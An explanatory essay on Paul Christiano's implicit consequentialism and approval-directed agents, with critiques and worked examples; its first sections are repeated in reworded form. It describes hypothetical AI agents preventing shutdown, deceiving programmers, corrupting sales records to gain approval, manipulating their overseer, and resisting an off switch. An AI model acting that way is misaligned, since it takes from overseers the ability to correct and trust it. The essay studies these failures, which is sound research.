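# Paul Christiano's "Implicit Consequentialism": Good Outcomes Without an Agent That Maximizes Them

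## What does the essay argue, and what program does it belong to?

Implicit consequentialism is Paul Christiano's name for the behaviour of a machine that acts as if it were steering toward good outcomes, while a person does all the reasoning about outcomes. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. He set out the idea in *Implicit consequentialism*, a text of about 150 words that he last edited on 3 February 2016. He claims that a machine that does whatever its user would tell it to do will act like a consequentialist if the user is one, but will have no goal of its own for its designers to get wrong.

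"Implicit Consequentialism" is part of a larger collection, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, supported the blog with a grant. "AI control" was Christiano's phrase for roughly what most people now call alignment. He described the blog as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems", and this short text is a sketch even by that standard, with no mechanism or experiment. It refers to "act-based approaches" but never to approval, the idea most readers associate with this part of his work. Longer companion essays give the detail, and some of the arguments below appear only in them.

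### Why a wrong goal is a worry

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Here the word describes a way of choosing. A consequentialist agent predicts the outcomes of its options and picks the option whose outcome it ranks highest. The entry on the subject at Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of alignment, gives the example of people who go to the airport because they expect to be in Oxford the next day, not because they like airports. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is also a consequentialist, but only about the board. Safety researchers are interested in agents that can follow a chain of effects from one domain into another, such as winning a chess game to get the tournament prize, using the money to rent a car, and driving to a supermarket to get milk.

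Because forecasts are uncertain, the agent needs scores it can average, not just a ranking of outcomes. If P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o when the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the score of that outcome, the agent picks the action a with the largest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. This rule places no restriction on a. If the agent expects being switched off to lower the sum, then preventing the switch-off scores well, and deceiving the programmers may too, even though neither appears in U. Blocking one such action tends to leave a very similar one available. A mistake in U is therefore worse than an ordinary defect, because the agent uses all its skill to act on it.

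Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their designer has true preferences over outcomes, and their agent maximizes a proxy that only approximates them. They compare two robots built without knowledge of the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function rearranges the world to suit that function. Under their conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information about the true preferences. The result depends heavily on those conditions, especially the assumption that maximizing an arbitrary objective is far worse than acting at random. They distinguish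 objectives that score outcomes, which the result concerns, from objectives that judge the agent's actions directly, as in training a system to imitate people. Christiano's proposals belong to the second group.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the step from a wrong goal to disaster. He observes that an agent may not pursue power even when power would help it reach its goals, because agents care about several things at once. He could use the money from a bank robbery, for example, but he would not rob the bank even if he could get away with it. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It rejected the suggestion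 of giving every living human tumours for research. This is decent evidence that such models understand what people would object to, but weaker evidence of how they would act, since answering a hypothetical question differs from carrying out a long task.

Christiano's argument requires only the premise that we should avoid capable agents with badly specified goals if we can. It does not depend on the stronger thesis that Thorstad attacks.

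### The machine that does what its user would say

Christiano avoids this with a thought experiment about a machine that carries out whatever instruction its user would give it. When the user is a consequentialist, he observes, "then so is the machine." Suppose the user wants to be in Oxford tomorrow. She would tell the machine to look up flights, buy a ticket, and order a taxi, so it does each in turn. Somebody watching could fairly describe the machine as an agent trying to get her to Oxford. But it is the user who predicts that the ticket will get her there and who wants to be there. If she changes her mind overnight, the machine cancels the taxi, because it has no goal of its own that favors the trip.

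This is the sense in which the machine's consequentialism "flows through the user's head". Christiano then claims that building the machine adds no new goals to the world, since it only amplifies reasoning already under way. He concludes that nobody can misspecify the machine's goals, because nobody specifies them. He calls this the best case for act-based approaches.

The conclusion is true, but narrower than it sounds. The machine does what the user *would* tell it to do, so it has to predict her instructions, and it can predict them badly. Somebody must also decide who counts as the user and under what conditions her imagined instruction is the one to follow. In *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on a closely related design, Christiano treats the definition of "the user" as an open problem and argues that a goal-directed design would face it too. His proposal replaces the risk of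 a wrong goal, which a capable agent would pursue with all its ability, with the risk of a wrong guess about the user's next instruction. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the wrong guesses get.

Christiano then raises three difficulties of his own. Two of them are that the system may be optimizing internally and that it "is itself optimized." To predict the next instruction of a good planner, a machine may have to do some planning, and according to Arbital's entry on consequentialism, an AI that imitates a human consequentialist must represent consequentialism somewhere inside itself. The machine was also shaped by a training process that kept whatever scored well, and that process may favour things that no user asked for. Christiano answers both difficulties by writing that the aim is for all of this optimization to reflect and amplify the user's preferences. This answer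 states what would have to be true for the argument to hold in a real system, but gives no reason to expect it.

The remaining difficulty is that the user reasons imperfectly and may want the AI to go beyond what she can do herself. Christiano again responds with an aim, which is for people to work with AI systems in teams that share human preferences and have more foresight than the individual systems they oversee. He ends by saying that the project does not seem easy but that he feels optimistic.

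In a comment on Arbital's *Implicit consequentialism*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a persistent critic of Christiano on these questions, objected to the name. He had wanted it for a process that optimizes for X because X happens to help with Y, without any model of how X and Y are connected. His example is natural selection. Spiders build webs because web-building ancestors left more offspring, not because any mind worked out that webs catch prey. Humans, by contrast, do explicit consequentialism, because they model the connection and search for strategies that exploit it. Yudkowsky suggested "proxy consequentialism" for Christiano's sense. Arbital's longer entry uses "pseudoconsequentialism" for something close to Yudkowsky's sense, and notes that such a process can be recognized when conditions change, because it is slow to adjust.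 Natural selection, for example, did not immediately respond when people began to use birth control.

The two senses are easy to confuse. Christiano's involves an explicit reasoner outside the machine, while Yudkowsky's doesn't require an explicit reasoner at all. They overlap where Christiano admits that the machine is itself optimized. Training is a selection process of the kind Yudkowsky wanted to name, and enough natural selection produced humans, who are explicit consequentialists.

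### Three designs guided by the next action

Christiano had been working toward this picture for more than a year. In December 2014 he published an essay that Arbital keeps as *Approval directed agents*. It describes an agent that takes whichever action it expects a human overseer would rate highest after long consideration. He offered this as an alternative to the goal-directed agents that most writers on AI safety had assumed. In a later essay, also on Arbital, he grouped several of his proposals under the label "act-based", which he credits to Yudkowsky. An act-based agent follows the user's preferences about the next action rather than her preferences about the final outcome.

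The essay names three designs. Approval-directed agents take the action the user would most approve of. Imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take. Narrow value learners infer which action the user would prefer them to take, and take it. In a game of chess, the approval-directed agent would estimate how highly the user would rate each legal move, and the imitation learner would estimate which move she would order. The narrow value learner would infer from her behaviour that she likes to get her king to safety early, so it would castle. The machine in "Implicit consequentialism" is closest to the imitation learner, since Christiano defines both by what the user would tell them to do. However, he remarks in the 2014 essay that approval-direction also amounts to doing what the overseer instructs if the agent knows exactly what its overseer will say.

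A later exchange with Yudkowsky, also on Arbital, has a simpler example. A user says something like "paint all the cars pink." A goal-directed agent might adopt pink cars as its objective and look for the most effective way to produce them. An act-based agent treats the sentence as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. She would care about how effectively a step gets the cars painted, but also about its side effects. Christiano wants the agent to learn that from her rejections, so that nobody has to write a rule about side effects in advance.

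Christiano says he does not know how sharp the distinction is between judging an action and judging an outcome, and he uses chess to show why. A player can have a preference about the move (castling looks best), about its consequences (he does not want to lose the bishop) or about the game (he wants to win). Beyond the game, he may want people to respect his research team, and beyond that he wants to live a fulfilling life. He can also have preferences about single steps in the thinking that produces a move. Somewhere along this scale "narrow" preferences turn into "broad" ones, and Christiano writes that he cannot say exactly where, or which of the many things that change along the way is the important one. This is awkward for the short text's claim that the machine contains no goals. Keeping the bishop is already an outcome, if a near one, so an agent guided by that preference has something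 like a small goal. The claim is strongest for preferences about single moves and gets weaker as the preferences get broader.

Christiano intended the approach to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote, and he saw no strong case for planning further ahead.

### The crater

An agent with no specified goal will sometimes guess wrongly about the user, but Christiano thinks a wrong guess usually does little harm. He argues in the act-based essay that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that the user would not approve of being killed, order it or prefer it. He pictures the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with the right one in the middle of "a massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will do things like ask the user what to do and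 refrain from manipulating her, which brings it closer to the right interpretation over time. A designer therefore only has to build an agent that starts somewhere in the crater. *Abstract approval-direction* makes the same point about an agent that considers taking the user's brain apart to learn everything it contains. Christiano says it does not take a genius to see that the user would refuse.

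Christiano reports an objection from Yudkowsky in a comment under his own essay. A system that learns to predict a human might generalize that the human takes and approves actions that maximize expected utility. It would then have to fill in what "utility" means, along with a decision theory and a set of prior beliefs, and it might fill them in differently than the human would. If killing the user maximized utility under those assumptions, the system would predict that she approves, and its model of her would in effect be a goal-directed agent.

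Christiano was unconvinced, because such a prediction would be wrong, and comically so to a human. For him, the dispute comes down to how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He allows that this may look easy only because we are humans predicting humans. Later evidence on this narrow question supports him. Models trained on human text now routinely predict that people object to being given tumours, as GPT-4o did in its exchange with Thorstad. But this kind of evidence does not address Yudkowsky's further worry that a simple system may seem to have learned a concept perfectly because the test problems resemble the training problems. The case that matters is a far more capable system in an unfamiliar situation, and it may not be possible to test that case until it is too late.

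Ryan Carey, another commenter under the act-based essay, raised a different problem, and I think a harder one for the crater.

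## What does the essay argue, and what program does it belong to?

Implicit consequentialism is Paul Christiano's name for a machine acting as if it were steering toward good outcomes while a person does all the reasoning about outcomes. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. He set out the idea in *Implicit consequentialism*, a text of about 150 words that he last edited on 3 February 2016. He claims that a machine that does whatever its user would tell it to do will act like a consequentialist if the user is one, but will have no goal of its own for its designers to get wrong.

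"Implicit Consequentialism" is part of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, supported with a grant. "AI control" was Christiano's phrase for roughly what most people now call alignment. He described the blog as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems", and this short essay is a sketch even by that standard. It contains no mechanism or experiment. It refers to "act-based approaches" but never to approval, which is central to the essays around it. Those essays are longer and contain the detail, and some of the arguments below appear only in them.

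### Why a wrong goal is a worry

A consequentialist agent, in the sense used here, predicts the outcomes of its options, ranks those outcomes and picks the option whose outcome ranks highest. In moral philosophy, consequentialism is instead the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of alignment, gives the example of people who go to the airport because they expect this to get them to Oxford by the next day, whether or not they like airports. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is also a consequentialist, but it considers only outcomes on the board. Safety researchers are interested in agents that can follow a chain of effects from one domain into another, such as playing a winning move to earn a tournament prize, using the prize to rent a car, and driving to a supermarket for milk.

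Because forecasts are uncertain, the agent needs scores it can average, not just a ranking of outcomes. If P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and U(o) is the score of that outcome, the agent picks the action that maximizes the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. This rule doesn't restrict which actions the agent may take. If the agent expects a lower sum after being switched off, then preventing the switch-off scores well, and deceiving the programmers may too, even though neither appears in U. Blocking one such action tends to leave a very similar one available. A mistake in U is therefore worse than an ordinary defect, because the agent uses all its skill to maximize the wrong scores.

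*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this worry. In its model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, and an agent maximizes a proxy that only approximates them. Under the paper's conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information about the true preferences. The result depends heavily on those conditions, especially the assumption that maximizing an arbitrary objective turns out far worse than acting at random. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function rearranges the world to suit that function. The paper treats separately objectives that judge the agent's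 actions directly, as in training a system to imitate people, and Christiano's proposals fall in that group.

Not everyone agrees that a wrong goal leads to disaster. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that an agent may not pursue power even when it would help the agent reach its goals, because agents care about several things at once. He could use the money from a bank robbery, but he would not rob the bank even if he could get away with it. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It rejected the suggestion of giving every living human tumours for research. This is decent evidence that such models understand what people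 would object to, but weaker evidence of how they would act, since answering a hypothetical question differs from carrying out a long task.

Christiano's argument depends only on the modest premise that one should avoid a capable agent with a badly specified goal if possible, not on the strong thesis that Thorstad attacks.

### The machine that does what its user would say

Christiano uses a thought experiment about a machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do. He observes that if the user is a consequentialist, "then so is the machine." Suppose the user wants to be in Oxford tomorrow. She would tell the machine to look up flights, buy a ticket and order a taxi, so it does each in turn. An observer could fairly describe the machine as an agent trying to get her to Oxford, but the prediction that the ticket will get her there and the preference for being there are both hers.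 If she changes her mind overnight, the machine cancels the taxi without resistance.

This is the sense in which the machine's consequentialism "flows through the user's head". Christiano then claims that building the machine adds no new goals to the world, since it only amplifies reasoning that was already happening. He concludes that nobody can misspecify the machine's goals, because nobody specifies them. He calls this the best case for act-based approaches.

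The conclusion is true, but narrower than it sounds. The machine does what it predicts the user would tell it to do, and that prediction can be badly wrong. Somebody must also decide who counts as the user and under what conditions her imagined instruction is the one to follow. Christiano treats the definition of "the user" as an open problem in *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on a closely related design, and argues that a goal-directed design would face it too. His proposal therefore replaces the risk of a wrong goal, which a capable agent would pursue with all its ability, with the risk of a wrong guess about the user's next instruction. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad the wrong guesses get.

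Christiano then raises three difficulties of his own. Two of them are that the system may be optimizing internally and that it "is itself optimized." To predict the next instruction of a good planner, a machine may have to do some planning; according to Arbital's entry on consequentialism, an AI that imitates a human consequentialist has to represent consequentialism somewhere within itself. The training process also shaped the machine by keeping whatever scored well, and that process may favour things that no user asked for. Christiano responds to both difficulties by writing that the aim is for all of this optimization to reflect and amplify the user's preferences. The argument holds in a real system only if this aim is met, and stating the aim gives no reason to expect that it will be.

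The remaining difficulty he discusses is that the user reasons imperfectly and may want the AI to do more than she can do herself. Again his aim is for people to work with AI systems in teams that share human preferences, with each team having more foresight than the individual systems it oversees. He ends by saying that the project does not seem easy but that he feels optimistic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a frequent critic of Christiano on these questions, objected to the name in a comment on Arbital's *Implicit consequentialism*. He had wanted the term for a process that optimizes for X, because X happens to help with Y, without any model of how X and Y are connected. Natural selection is his example. Spiders build webs that catch prey because web-building ancestors left more offspring, and no mind worked out that webs catch flies.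 Humans, by contrast, do explicit consequentialism, meaning that they model the connection and search for strategies that exploit it. Yudkowsky suggested "proxy consequentialism" for Christiano's sense. Arbital's longer entry uses "pseudoconsequentialism" for something close to Yudkowsky's sense. According to the entry, the difference from real foresight shows as soon as conditions change; human genes, for example, did not adjust at once when people began to use birth control.

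The two senses are easy to confuse, but Christiano's involves an explicit reasoner outside the machine, while Yudkowsky's doesn't require one. They overlap at one point in Christiano's text, where he admits that the machine is itself optimized. Training is a selection process of just the kind Yudkowsky wanted to name, and natural selection eventually produced human beings, who are explicit consequentialists.

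### Three designs guided by the next action

Christiano had been working toward this picture for more than a year. In December 2014 he published an essay now on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. It describes an agent that takes whichever action it expects a human overseer would rate highest after long consideration. He offered this as an alternative to the goal-directed agents that most writers on AI safety had assumed. In a later essay, also on Arbital, he grouped several of his proposals under the label "act-based", which he credits to Yudkowsky. An act-based agent follows the user's preferences about its next action and leaves her preferences about the final outcome to her.

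The essay names three designs. Approval-directed agents take the action the user would most approve of. Imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take. Narrow value learners infer which action the user would prefer them to take, and take it. In a game of chess, the approval-directed agent would estimate how highly the user would rate each legal move, and the imitation learner would estimate which move she would order. The narrow value learner would infer from her behaviour that she likes to get her king to safety early, so it would castle. The machine in "Implicit consequentialism" is closest to the imitation learner, since Christiano defines both by what the user would tell them to do. But the difference between approval-direction and imitation can disappear, since Christiano remarks in the 2014 essay that if the agent knows exactly what its overseer will say, approval-direction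 amounts to doing what the overseer instructs.

A separate exchange with Yudkowsky, also on Arbital, uses a plainer example in which a user says something like "paint all the cars pink." A goal-directed agent might adopt pink cars as its objective and look for the most effective way to get them. An act-based agent treats the sentence as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. She would care about how effectively a step gets the cars painted, but also about its side effects. Christiano wants the agent to learn her concern about side effects from the steps she rejects, so that nobody has to write a rule about them in advance.

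Christiano does not know how sharp the distinction is between judging an action and judging an outcome, and he uses chess to show why. A player can have a preference about the move (castling looks best), about its consequences (he does not want to lose the bishop) or about the game (he wants to win). Beyond the game, he may want people to respect his research team, and beyond that he wants to live a fulfilling life. Preferences can also be about single steps in the thinking that produces a move. Somewhere along this scale "narrow" preferences turn into "broad" ones, and Christiano writes that it is not clear to him which of the many changes along the way are the important ones. This is a problem for the short text's claim that the machine contains no goals. Keeping the bishop is already an outcome, if a near one, so an agent guided by that preference has something like a small goal. The claim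 is strongest for preferences about single moves and gets weaker as the preferences get broader.

Christiano meant this kind of human oversight to last, at most, until society had become perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was when he wrote. He saw no strong case for planning further ahead.

### The crater

An agent with no specified goal may guess wrongly about what the user wants, but Christiano thinks a wrong guess usually does little harm. He argues in the act-based essay that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that the user would not approve of being killed, would not do it herself and would not prefer it. He pictures a landscape of possible interpretations of human preferences, with the right one in the middle of "a massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough. A designer only has to get the agent to start somewhere in the crater, because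 from there it will do things like asking the user what to do and refraining from manipulating her, which bring it closer to the right interpretation over time. *Abstract approval-direction* makes the same point about an agent that considers taking the user's brain apart to learn everything it contains. Christiano writes that it does not take a genius to see that the user would refuse.

Yudkowsky disagreed, and Christiano reports the objection in a comment under his own essay. A system that learns to predict a human might conclude that the human takes and approves actions that maximize expected utility. It would then have to fill in a meaning for "utility", a decision theory and a set of prior beliefs, and it might fill them in differently than the human would. If killing the user maximized expected utility under those assumptions, the system could do it, and would then be acting as a goal-directed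 agent even though it had learned only to predict a person.

Christiano was not convinced, because such a prediction would be wrong, and comically so to a human. He thinks the dispute depends on how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He leaves open how far this looks easy only because the people judging it are human. Later evidence favours him on this narrow question. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is a small example, in which a model trained on human text easily identified what was wrong with the tumour experiment. But that kind of evidence does not address a further worry of Yudkowsky's. A simple system may seem to have learned a concept perfectly because the test problems match the training problems, and it may not be possible to test the case that matters, a far more capable system in an unfamiliar situation, until it is too late.

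Ryan Carey, another commenter under the act-based essay, raised a different and arguably harder problem. He granted that actions close to the good-enough ones might also be good, so long as the agent draws its actions from roughly the range of things people do. But an agent that searches for the best-scoring action considers options that no person would think of, and the option with the highest predicted rating may be the one about which the prediction, or the overseer, is most mistaken. Carey mentions quantilizing as an alternative, in which the agent picks at random among the better-scoring humanlike actions instead of taking the top scorer. His point applies most to the approval-directed agent, which maximizes a rating. The imitation learner, like the machine in the short text, reproduces one predicted instruction and is less likely to stray. But a machine that only does what people would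 have done cannot do much more than they can, and Christiano concedes that users may want it to.

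## How can judging single actions lead to good outcomes?

A person who rates a single action can consider all the consequences he expects it to have. Christiano uses this to explain how an agent with no goal of its own could still steer toward good outcomes. The agent is limited, however, because the person's ratings can only reflect consequences he foresees.

### The approval rule

Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital has two characters, Hugh, who is the human overseer, and Arthur, the approval-directed agent that has to predict Hugh's ratings. If Arthur includes a system that answers questions in plain English, the prediction is easy to describe. Arthur asks what Hugh would say if he understood the situation, had a few hours to think, and had to score the action between 0 and 1. Written beside the rule of a consequentialist agent, this looks like a small change:

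- Consequentialist agent: choose a to maximize E[U(o) | a], the expected score of the outcome o that follows a.
- Approval-directed agent: choose a to maximize E[approval(a)], the expected rating Hugh would give a.

Both agents maximize something, and one reader of the essay asked whether checking every action to find the one with the highest score was the same goal-direction Christiano wanted to avoid. The two rules are similar, but the consequentialist agent forecasts outcomes itself, while Arthur only has to forecast a rating. Hugh forecasts the outcomes when he decides what the rating should be. Christiano tells Hugh to rate a above b if he expects a to have better consequences. If Hugh follows this exactly, approval(a) can be the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) from the previous section, with Hugh's probabilities and scores in place of the agent's. *MONA* (2025), a later proposal for training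 agents, bases its reward partly on such a forecast by the overseer.

Another reader objected that Christiano had only moved the difficulty of capturing human values, because people judge a movement by its purpose. If Arthur proposes to move its foot, Hugh can't evaluate the proposal until he knows whether Arthur is walking over to water the plants or to release a virus. Christiano agreed that Hugh has to reason about his own goals and that Arthur has to predict where this reasoning leads, so the complexity of human values ends up in Arthur's predictions. He thinks mistakes do less harm there. If Hugh is bored and rates everything superficially, for example, Arthur does careless work but doesn't aggressively pursue a warped version of Hugh's values. Someone should soon notice the carelessness, unless Hugh has been approving actions that conceal it.

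### An action the overseer does not understand

Suppose Arthur manages a shop and has three options. All the numbers here are invented.

| Action | Measured return | Hugh's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A: reorder the best-selling item | 1 | 1 |
| B: discount the slow-selling stock | 3 | 3 |
| C: change the pricing code in a way Hugh can't follow | 5 | 0 |

A consequentialist agent that scores outcomes by measured return takes C. Arthur takes B, because Hugh can't make sense of C and rates it zero. If C is brilliant pricing, the shop has lost 2. If C works by corrupting the sales record, Hugh's rating has saved the shop from a fraud. The measured return is 5 in both cases, so Hugh can't use it to tell which case he is in.

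Let q be the probability that C is genuine and worth 5, and suppose a cheat is worth 0. The true expected return of C is then 5q, so B is better whenever q is below 0.6. If the cheat also does damage worth 5, the break-even point rises to 0.8. Arthur's caution therefore sacrifices little expected value unless strange plans usually work.

Hugh could avoid the loss by approving C because similar actions have turned out well before. Christiano thinks this reasoning is too important to give up, and that an overseer who refused to use it would get a much less useful agent. But it also allows cheating to win approval again. A commenter gave him the example of someone who defends a network with an imperfect attack detector. She tries many things, and one of them happens to make the detector wrongly report no attack. The record shows a success, so she does it much more often. She now approves actions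 based on their measured return, which is also how the consequentialist agent chooses them.

### The bridge

In the shop example Hugh knows less than Arthur, but problems can also arise when the overseer knows more. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a rating of 1 and every other action a rating of 0. Driving across is best if the bridge is sound, and a detour is best if it isn't, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for the detour, and it drives. Driving onto a bridge that collapses gets the same rating of 0 as taking a needless detour, so Arthur takes whichever action is most likely to be the best one.

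One fix is for Hugh to rate each action by how good it was given what Arthur knew. Even if Hugh knows the bridge is sound, he rates driving highly only if Arthur knew it too. The other fix is to scale the ratings to the harm. Suppose a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.995. With a 1% risk of collapse, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now beats it. A rating of 0.9 for the detour would be too low. For the detour to win at that risk, Hugh has to count the collapse as more than a hundred times as bad as the delay.

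Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. He says this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. When the stakes are high, he adds, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even if Arthur has predicted him correctly. This habit helps when Arthur is unknowingly wrong about what Hugh wants.

### The ceiling, and how to raise it

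Arthur acts only on plans that look good both to it and to Hugh, so Christiano thinks the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less capable. He admits that this is less than one might want, since a chess-playing Arthur should make moves that are actually good rather than moves Hugh thinks are good.

However, the limit applies to a hypothetical Hugh, who can be a better judge than the real one. The real Hugh doesn't need to be present, because a hundred Arthurs can predict what he would say. The hypothetical Hugh can spend far longer on each decision than would be practical for a real person, with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also judge smaller steps, rating each choice about which line of play to examine next and letting those choices determine the final move. Christiano argues that if Hugh thinks hard about each of billions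 of tiny decisions, the resulting system can be much smarter than he is.

Long reflection is also risky, because someone who thinks about a question for a very long time may end up with different priorities or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. Christiano prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, Christiano argues that a few hours could be enough to judge an AI's plans, because to judge an action well the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more." To judge a whole future, which may span billions of years, the overseer might first have to become far wiser than anyone alive. Christiano's example is an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh doesn't have to find out which box contains it, only which is more likely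 to, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

This is enough because of a standard fact about probability. Suppose the AI's evidence makes box A 70% likely to contain the diamond, and Hugh rates each box by his own probability that it contains the diamond. Hugh may have further evidence, so the AI might expect him to rate box A at 90% with probability 0.6 and at 40% with probability 0.4. The average is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70, the same as the AI's own probability. The two must match if Hugh has all of the AI's evidence and both reason coherently from the same starting assumptions, so predicting Hugh's rating is as good as predicting where the diamond is. If the AI has noticed a clue that Hugh has missed, the match is no longer guaranteed, and Hugh is back in the position of judging action C.

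So the approach depends on whether Hugh can keep up with what his agent knows. Christiano's main idea, in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, is to let the overseer and the agent become more capable together. By thinking for a long time, a weaker agent can oversee one slightly smarter than itself, and that agent can then oversee the next. Hugh consults a second instance of Arthur while he rates Arthur's proposals. He oversees this second instance too, and can have Arthur's help in doing so. Arthur helps little at first, but as it learns from Hugh's ratings, the two together become a better overseer, and Arthur learns more from the later ratings than it did from the early ones.

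Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns this into a procedure that Christiano says a programmer could have written at the time, although it would have performed poorly. One learning system proposes an action, and the larger system takes it 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, a second learning system decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, and she can start as many other approval-directed agents as she likes to help her look for faults. The proposer learns only from the cases she scores, so training pushes it toward actions that would survive her review.

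This works only if AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they make them, and if the operator and her assistants can tell a correct explanation from one that is merely plausible. Christiano calls the demand for explanations "a tall order." Training a drone to fly well seems much easier than training it to explain why a particular motor command is the right response to a gust of wind.

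The difficulty remains. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), whose author likes the approval idea but doubts Christiano's methods for building it, imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is made up to stand for an idea that neither the overseer nor a learned imitation of him understands. The agent would have to use an imitation because even one person going about his day considers millions of plans a year, and nobody could hire enough people to check them all. Breaking the idea into smaller, more familiar ones might help. Whether every good idea can be broken up this way is an open question, and Christiano's optimism depends on most of them being divisible like this.

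Current practice slightly supports Christiano's preference for judging steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who review only the outputs of AI agents can't reliably catch their errors, and that people have to assess what an agent is doing while it runs. This counts against having Hugh look only at finished work, but it doesn't show that he would do well by looking at every step.

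### Which Hugh?

The rule refers to what Hugh *would* say after thinking, which may differ from what he says now. For years readers were unsure which Christiano meant. Wei Dai, who questioned him about it at length, pointed out that Christiano's early examples involved modest preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Later Christiano wrote as if a short-term preference could be a wish to make money and stay in control of the company that makes it, or to acquire influence for whatever one turns out to want. Wei Dai suspected that the vague term covered both kinds of preference, and that the small ones made the AI sound safe while the large ones made it sound competitive.

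Christiano replied that he never meant approval-direction and the other two act-based designs to exceed the overseer. He intended them as one step in a larger scheme, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), where the AI that people finally use has learned from an overseer smarter than itself. He also distinguished two terms that readers had confused. A "short-term" preference is about what happens soon, such as the next action. A preference "on reflection" is one the person would have after thinking well, perhaps with AI help.

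According to Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, when Christiano writes about preferences he usually means a person's "actual" preferences, not those she would state if asked today, and most people now use "act-based" for an AI that serves short-term preferences on reflection. A commenter under the list explains this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a network that suggests moves with a search through possible continuations. Its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move the network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it settles on after a long search. Another commenter adds that in the ideal case, the rating a move receives on reflection is the probability of winning after making it. A judgment about a single move can therefore account for the rest of the game, if the search has been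 done.

This reading makes the agent more useful but less obedient. Suppose Hugh reaches for the off switch and Arthur predicts that Hugh, on reflection, would want Arthur to keep running. If Arthur follows Hugh's considered preferences, it might resist him. Wei Dai notes in his list that this can happen even if the agent has correctly learned that Hugh currently wants to be able to correct it, because it may extrapolate his reflection wrongly. Christiano answered that an agent with a decent understanding of people should usually be right when it departs from what they say, but he allowed that one may want to enforce obedience to the off switch anyway, for robustness. That seems wise, because the argument that a machine can easily tell its user wouldn't approve of being killed is most convincing for the user as she is now, and gets weaker as the imagined reflection gets longer.

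Hugh may also not be one person. According to Wei Dai, such an AI would in practice serve a mix of preferences from the end user, the developer who oversees it, and perhaps the police or other government agencies. It might therefore not let the end user change it at all.

### Manipulating the overseer

An agent that wants high ratings could earn them or manipulate the person who gives them. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* draws on the researcher Abram Demski to explain how approval-direction is supposed to prevent manipulation. If an agent maximizes the evaluation a human will eventually give, brainwashing him would help it succeed. If the agent instead evaluates its plans by the human's current judgment, that plan scores badly, because he hasn't been brainwashed and finds the idea appalling. The post compares this to a man who wants the approval of an honest friend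 he admires. He doesn't try to get it by faking honesty, because when he imagines the friend judging that plan, the friend disapproves.

Whether Arthur has this property depends on how its builders define the rating. In one version, Arthur learns from examples to predict whatever rating Hugh will later enter. A commenter asked what would happen if Arthur found an argument that would give Hugh alien values and a high opinion of Arthur. Christiano reduced the case to two actions, NULL, which does nothing, and HACK, which corrupts Hugh. To use invented numbers, suppose Hugh would rate NULL at 0.6 and HACK at 0, while a corrupted Hugh would rate NULL at 0 and HACK at 1. An agent that maximizes its next reward would choose HACK, because it would get 1 for corrupting Hugh and only 0.6 for leaving him alone. Arthur first estimates the probability p that Hugh will be corrupted, then uses the same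 p to rate both actions. NULL gets 0.6 × (1 − p) and HACK gets p, so Arthur chooses HACK only if p is above 0.375.

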